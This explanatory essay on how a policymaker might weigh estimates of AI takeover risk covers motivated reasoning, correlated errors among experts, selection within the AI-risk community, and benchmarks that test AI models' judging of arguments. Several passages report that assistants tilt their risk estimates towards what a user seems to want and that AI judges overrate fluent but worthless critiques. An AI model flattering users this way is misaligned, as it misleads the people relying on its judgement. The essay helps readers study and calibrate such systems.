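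Modest biases can add up because they operate at different stages, such as choosing which arguments to read and judging how strong they are. Suppose the evidence is perfectly balanced, and each independent argument for or against has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A researcher who starts at 50% and reads six arguments on each side stays at 50%. If she reads eight on her own side and four on the other, she ends at 84%. If she also slightly overrates the arguments she likes, at 1.6, and underrates the others, at 1.4, she ends at 92% without having done anything that would feel dishonest.

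Strong views can make this worse. In a 2006 study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, the people with the strongest political beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly thinking of objections. They did this even though they had been asked to set their feelings aside.

Motives can also improve someone's reasoning. In a puzzle that asks people to test a rule, only about 15% of participants usually looked for evidence that could refute it. Erica Dawson and colleagues (2002) found that about 50% did so when the rule implied that they were more likely to die early. People are better at finding flaws in claims they would hate to be true, so the minister should ask worried researchers to criticise the case for calm and unworried ones to criticise the case for alarm.

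People who worry about AI risk and people who don't both have motives for believing what they do. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is a first-person account by someone who had a well-paid, respected skill in computing and wanted only cosmic significance as well, which working to save the world seemed to offer. People who have predicted disaster for years may also want to be proved right, or may be proud of facing facts that others avoid. People who aren't worried may want to look forward to a wonderful future, and some have salaries and shares that depend on AI companies growing.

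It's hard to tell reliably whether an opponent's view comes from their motives. Andrew Little (2025) proved that when researchers can neither observe people's prior beliefs nor randomly assign their motives, any pattern that looks like motivated reasoning could come from an unbiased person with a different prior. Experiments can separate the two explanations by assigning motives at random. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) falsely told people that their personalities matched the character of a randomly chosen country, and put them on a team such as "team France". Even this trivial loyalty slightly biased their judgements.

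A motive affects how much someone's opinion counts as evidence, but it doesn't make the opinion false. An adviser who would call AI dangerous (or safe) whatever the truth gives the minister no evidence by saying so, and neither does a community that looks for arguments on only one side. Averaging the opinions of two such advisers doesn't fix this, because even opposite biases may not cancel out. She would do better to look at the reasons they give, or to find someone who has changed his mind against his own interests.

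### Why twenty colleagues may be worth only two

Asking other people corrects the minister's errors only if those people don't make the same errors. Researchers who share a framework use the same concepts, examples and assumptions. This helps them work together, but if an assumption is wrong, it misleads all of them in the same direction.

Statisticians can express the loss as a smaller number of people. Suppose *n* people each make an error of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of an error is its average squared size, if errors average zero. The variance of the group's average error is:

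one person's variance × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If the errors were independent, *r* would be zero and this would simply be one person's variance divided by the number of people. So the group is as informative as this many independent people:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 people whose errors correlate at 0.5, it is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors | 20 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
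|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A group's effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however large the group is. If the correlation r is 0.5, a million people count for no more than two independent people.

Shared errors are also hard to see from inside the group. Suppose each person's estimate is typically off by 10 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 estimates will typically differ from their average by only about 7 points, because an error that everyone makes doesn't cause disagreement. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would divide 7 by the square root of 20 and expect the average to be off by 1.6 points, when it will typically be off by 7.2.

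One outsider can therefore be very useful. A twenty-first member of the group would raise its effective number by about 0.004, while an equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to the group's would raise it by 1. An outsider whose typical error was twice as large as theirs would still add 0.25. To get the full benefit, the minister has to give much more weight to the outsider than to any one member of the group.

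The 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI researchers' errors about extinction, because doing so would require knowing the right answers. The correlation is probably not near zero among people who have read the same books, work in the same few cities and cite each other. This applies equally to economists who doubt the risk and safety researchers who worry about it.

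### How communities select people and arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that selection had distorted the case for AI risk. He wrote that a small, clever community had spent years producing arguments that AI would be dangerous, and that no community had put similar effort into arguments against. He put the chance of doom at about 10% and was objecting to people who put it at 80% or more.

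One of Sempere's colleagues compared this to Christian theology. Many more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a newcomer finds a prepared answer to every objection and may conclude that the defenders have the better case. Similarly, someone who hears about AI takeover and thinks the chance is below one in a million is likely to work on something else. Her reasons for that estimate would probably be weak if you asked for them, but it is unfair to compare them with the arguments for AI risk, because she hasn't spent years improving hers.

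A simple example shows how selection inflates agreement within a field. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AI risk and 200 find it convincing. Half of those 200 join the field, as do 2% of the other 800. The field then has 100 believers and 16 doubters, so 86% of its members are convinced. Now suppose the case is much stronger and convinces 400 of the 1,000. If people join at the same rates, 94% of the field's members will be convinced. The share of newcomers persuaded has doubled, but the share of believers in the field has risen by only eight percentage points. So the minister would learn more about the strength of the case from how many newcomers it persuades than from how many specialists believe it.

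Even newcomers may not react independently. Sempere says that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area often raises people's estimates of the risk, and suspects social pressure is the reason. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people, and thought that separating people from their normal lives made them more receptive to new ideas, right or wrong. This is a reason to give these changes of mind less weight, but people might also change their minds after moving because they learn more, or move because they are already becoming worried.

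Sempere's colleagues also replied to the argument. One pointed out that defenders of evolution have long lists of answers to creationists, who rarely know the answers exist, and evolution is still true. A young scientific theory that turned out to be right could also have attracted mostly sympathisers at first. Selection therefore makes a consensus weaker evidence but doesn't show that it is wrong. If the minister had raised her credence from 10% to 40% because most specialists were worried, learning about selection should move her back towards 10%, but it gives her no reason to go below it.

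Sceptics have also done more work since then. Narayanan and Kapoor, Belrose and Pope, and titotal have published long criticisms that specialists took seriously enough to answer. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument provide a partial test of what happens when sceptics are paid to keep thinking about the subject, and their estimates remained low. This fits Sempere's suspicion that people who leave the field have something to contribute. However, the forecasters had spent far less time on the subject than the specialists.

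Sempere warned that he might be rationalising an uneasy feeling, and that he was mostly reacting to a worldview he had come across between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. Selection can also push risk estimates down. People who think that building advanced AI is likely to kill everyone are less likely to take a job building it, so low estimates from a company's engineers are weaker evidence for the minister than they seem.

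### Testing AI assistants on arguments

An AI assistant has read far more than any adviser and can criticise an argument in seconds. When a question has no known answer, the minister could check how good those criticisms are by comparing the assistant's verdicts on individual arguments with those of careful people.

Cooper and colleagues built LMCA, their dataset of rated arguments, for this purpose. Each entry contains a short text defending a position and a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. The others are correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (material that contributes nothing), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and an overall score.

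Multiplying a critique's strength by its centrality gives the share of a believer's credence that it should remove. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, so there is a 75% chance that at least one is. Refuting X would lower the 75% by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that only makes X half as likely has a strength of 0.5. The product is 1/6, so the 75% should fall by one sixth, to 62.5%.

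One entry claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave the critique an overall score of 0 or 0.05, because a statement about what someone believes is factual even if the belief is a moral one. The problem is in the second premise, which implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave the same critique 0.9 and praised its insight.

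The human ratings also have errors. To measure them, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. The group then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. On a combined measure where 0 means perfect agreement, the raters' first scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final scores by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from that average by 0.17.

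Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Some raters had also misjudged what share of a critique's claims were correct. The group resolved most of these disagreements, but three large ones remained. In one, raters had different intuitions about whether a person born without legs is as unfree as a person whose government removed their legs at birth. The raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions.

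People who talk for seven hours usually agree more afterwards, even if they are no closer to the truth. The group tried to prevent this by telling raters to change a score only for reasons related to the argument, not just because others disagreed. The raters were still colleagues with similar interests, so their errors are probably correlated.

The dataset also depends heavily on Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the current one. The current version has 2,140 ratings, so more than half of its critiques have only one. Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. When only Cooper rated a critique, that average is just her rating, so a model that shared her mistakes would score better than one that avoided them.

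### What the Conceptual Reasoning Index measures

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. LMCA counts for 60% of the index, multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations such as dealing with a copy of oneself, count for 20%, and a consistency test called ACCoRD counts for the other 20%. Random guessing would score zero. Because the human ratings are noisy, the researchers think a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, which puts the ceiling for the index at about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100).

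In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, give or take 2.1. Top scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year. Two of the six researchers behind the index work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent test would be useful.

Most of the index measures how closely a model agrees with a few people about the quality of arguments. A model could agree with them very closely and still give a badly wrong probability of AI takeover. So a score of 73.6 doesn't mean that the model is right about 74% of conceptual questions, or that the minister should give its conclusions a credence of 0.74.

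The consistency test is closer to what the minister needs, because models answer it with probabilities. For example, one copy of a model gives the probability of A, another copy gives the probability of both A and B, and the second number should be no higher than the first. The full set has nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked by hand.

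The minister can run this kind of test herself. Suppose that in separate conversations an assistant puts the chance that capable systems will want power at 40%, the chance that people will fail to stop them if they do at 30%, and the chance of both at 20%. The first two figures imply a 12% chance of both, so at least one of the three must be wrong, though she can't tell which. The researchers see such inconsistency as a good sign that one shouldn't trust a model's reasoning on those questions.

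A model can pass the consistency test and still be wrong, because very different sets of credences can each be consistent. A thermometer stuck at 20°C also gives consistent readings. The test is useful because it needs no record of outcomes, but without that record it can't show whether a model is calibrated.

### Fluency, agreement and confidence

AI assistants' criticism is least reliable where it is most likely to impress a reader. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment in which an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rated critiques that an expert had judged almost worthless. The model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the critiques written by AI and 10% of those written by people. After the researchers trained it on the expert's ratings of other critiques, it gave no critique of either kind such a high score in that test.

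The model may have rated critiques highly for fluent, confident prose rather than good reasoning. But the dataset's creators deliberately included some AI-written critiques that earlier AI judges had overrated, which probably made the gap larger. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had become better at predicting the expert's ratings, including any mistakes in them, and hadn't just memorised a style of writing.

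This makes it risky to have one AI system write an argument and another check it. If both tend to rate the same kind of prose highly, the second will often approve the first one's mistakes.

Asking the same model many times has a similar weakness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) studies self-consistency, the rate at which a model gives the same final answer when asked repeatedly. Earlier work it cites found that the later stages of training tend to make reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, overconfident and bad at declining to answer. Self-consistency can help correct this. The paper's method learns to predict self-consistency from pairs of answers to many questions, so it can better estimate confidence in a single new answer.

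The method worked well on mathematics and factual questions, where the answers a model repeats are more often right. Zollo and colleagues are explicit that self-consistency isn't a probability of being correct, and they show what separates the two:

error in stated confidence ≤ error in predicting agreement + gap between agreement and correctness

More data can shrink the first term on the right. The second depends on the subject, and researchers can measure it only where they know the answers. If a model gives the same answer about AI takeover nine times out of ten, the minister has learned which answer it usually produces, but that answer could still be any distance from the truth.

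An assistant may also adjust its answers to what its user wants to hear, because developers train models partly to please people. The minister can measure this by asking about the risk in two separate conversations, sounding worried in one and sceptical in the other. If she gets 30% the first time and 8% the second, her tone has shifted the answer by 22 percentage points. Asking neutrally removes the most obvious cause of the shift, but the answer could still be wrong.

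AI assistants' persuasiveness is another problem. A 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found large language models more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. If an assistant can write an excellent case for almost any conclusion, true or false, then by the earlier test for persuasive arguments, an excellent case is hardly any evidence. The minister should therefore change her credence only in response to particular facts or steps that she can check.

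### Whether help improves judgement

An AI assistant can make people's answers more accurate and still make their credences worse. Suppose people answering yes-or-no questions are right 60% of the time on their own and say they are 65% confident. With an assistant, they are right 70% of the time but say they are 90% confident. Their Brier score gets slightly worse, rising from 0.24 to 0.25. If they had said they were 70% confident, it would have improved to 0.21. So an experiment on AI help should record people's confidence as well as their answers, and should give the assistant to a random half of the participants.

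In a small, informal example from the LMCA project, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings of the shared critiques before the group discussion, with the best AI judges' ratings available for comparison. The average distance between her ratings and the group's final average fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Her impression was that the AI judges had added little and that most of the improvement came from checking her work a second time, but there was no comparison group to test this. Her experience suggests that an experiment on AI help should also give the unaided group time for a second look.

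### When everyone consults the same model

An AI model that improves each researcher's estimate can make the group's average worse. Suppose 20 researchers make independent estimates that are typically off by 10 points, so their average is typically off by only 2.2 points. Each then consults the same AI model, whose estimate is typically off by 8 points, and moves their own estimate halfway to the model's.

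| | Before consulting the model | After consulting it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one researcher | 10 points | 6.4 points |
| Typical error of the group's average | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Typical error that the spread of answers suggests | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

Each researcher has good reason to be pleased with the model, because it has made her own estimate more accurate. But every researcher's estimate now includes half of the model's error, so averaging the estimates can't remove it. The correlation between the researchers' errors has risen from zero to about 0.4, and the average of their 20 estimates is now as accurate as the average of about 2.4 independent estimates with errors of the new, smaller size.

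The effect on calibration is worse than the effect on accuracy. The researchers' answers are now closer together, so the group looks more certain. If the minister used the spread of their answers to calculate a range meant to contain the truth 95% of the time, it would do so only about 40% of the time.

The result is different if the researchers already shared a framework and their errors correlated at 0.5. The group's average would then typically have been off by 7.2 points, and moving halfway to the model's estimate would reduce that to 5.4, because the model would be the outsider. This improvement depends on the model's errors being unrelated to the researchers', which is doubtful when the model has learned from the same books and essays. Consulting several companies' models may not help much either if those models learned from mostly the same text.

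The minister can avoid most of the damage by counting the model's estimate only once. She should collect each researcher's estimate before they talk to the model. She can then average those estimates and combine the result with the model's own. On these figures, the model's estimate should get about 7% of the weight if the researchers' errors are independent, and about 45% if they correlate at 0.5. She should also keep the estimates researchers make after talking to the model. If they all move towards its estimate by a similar amount, she can ask them what reason it gave and whether any of them checked that reason.
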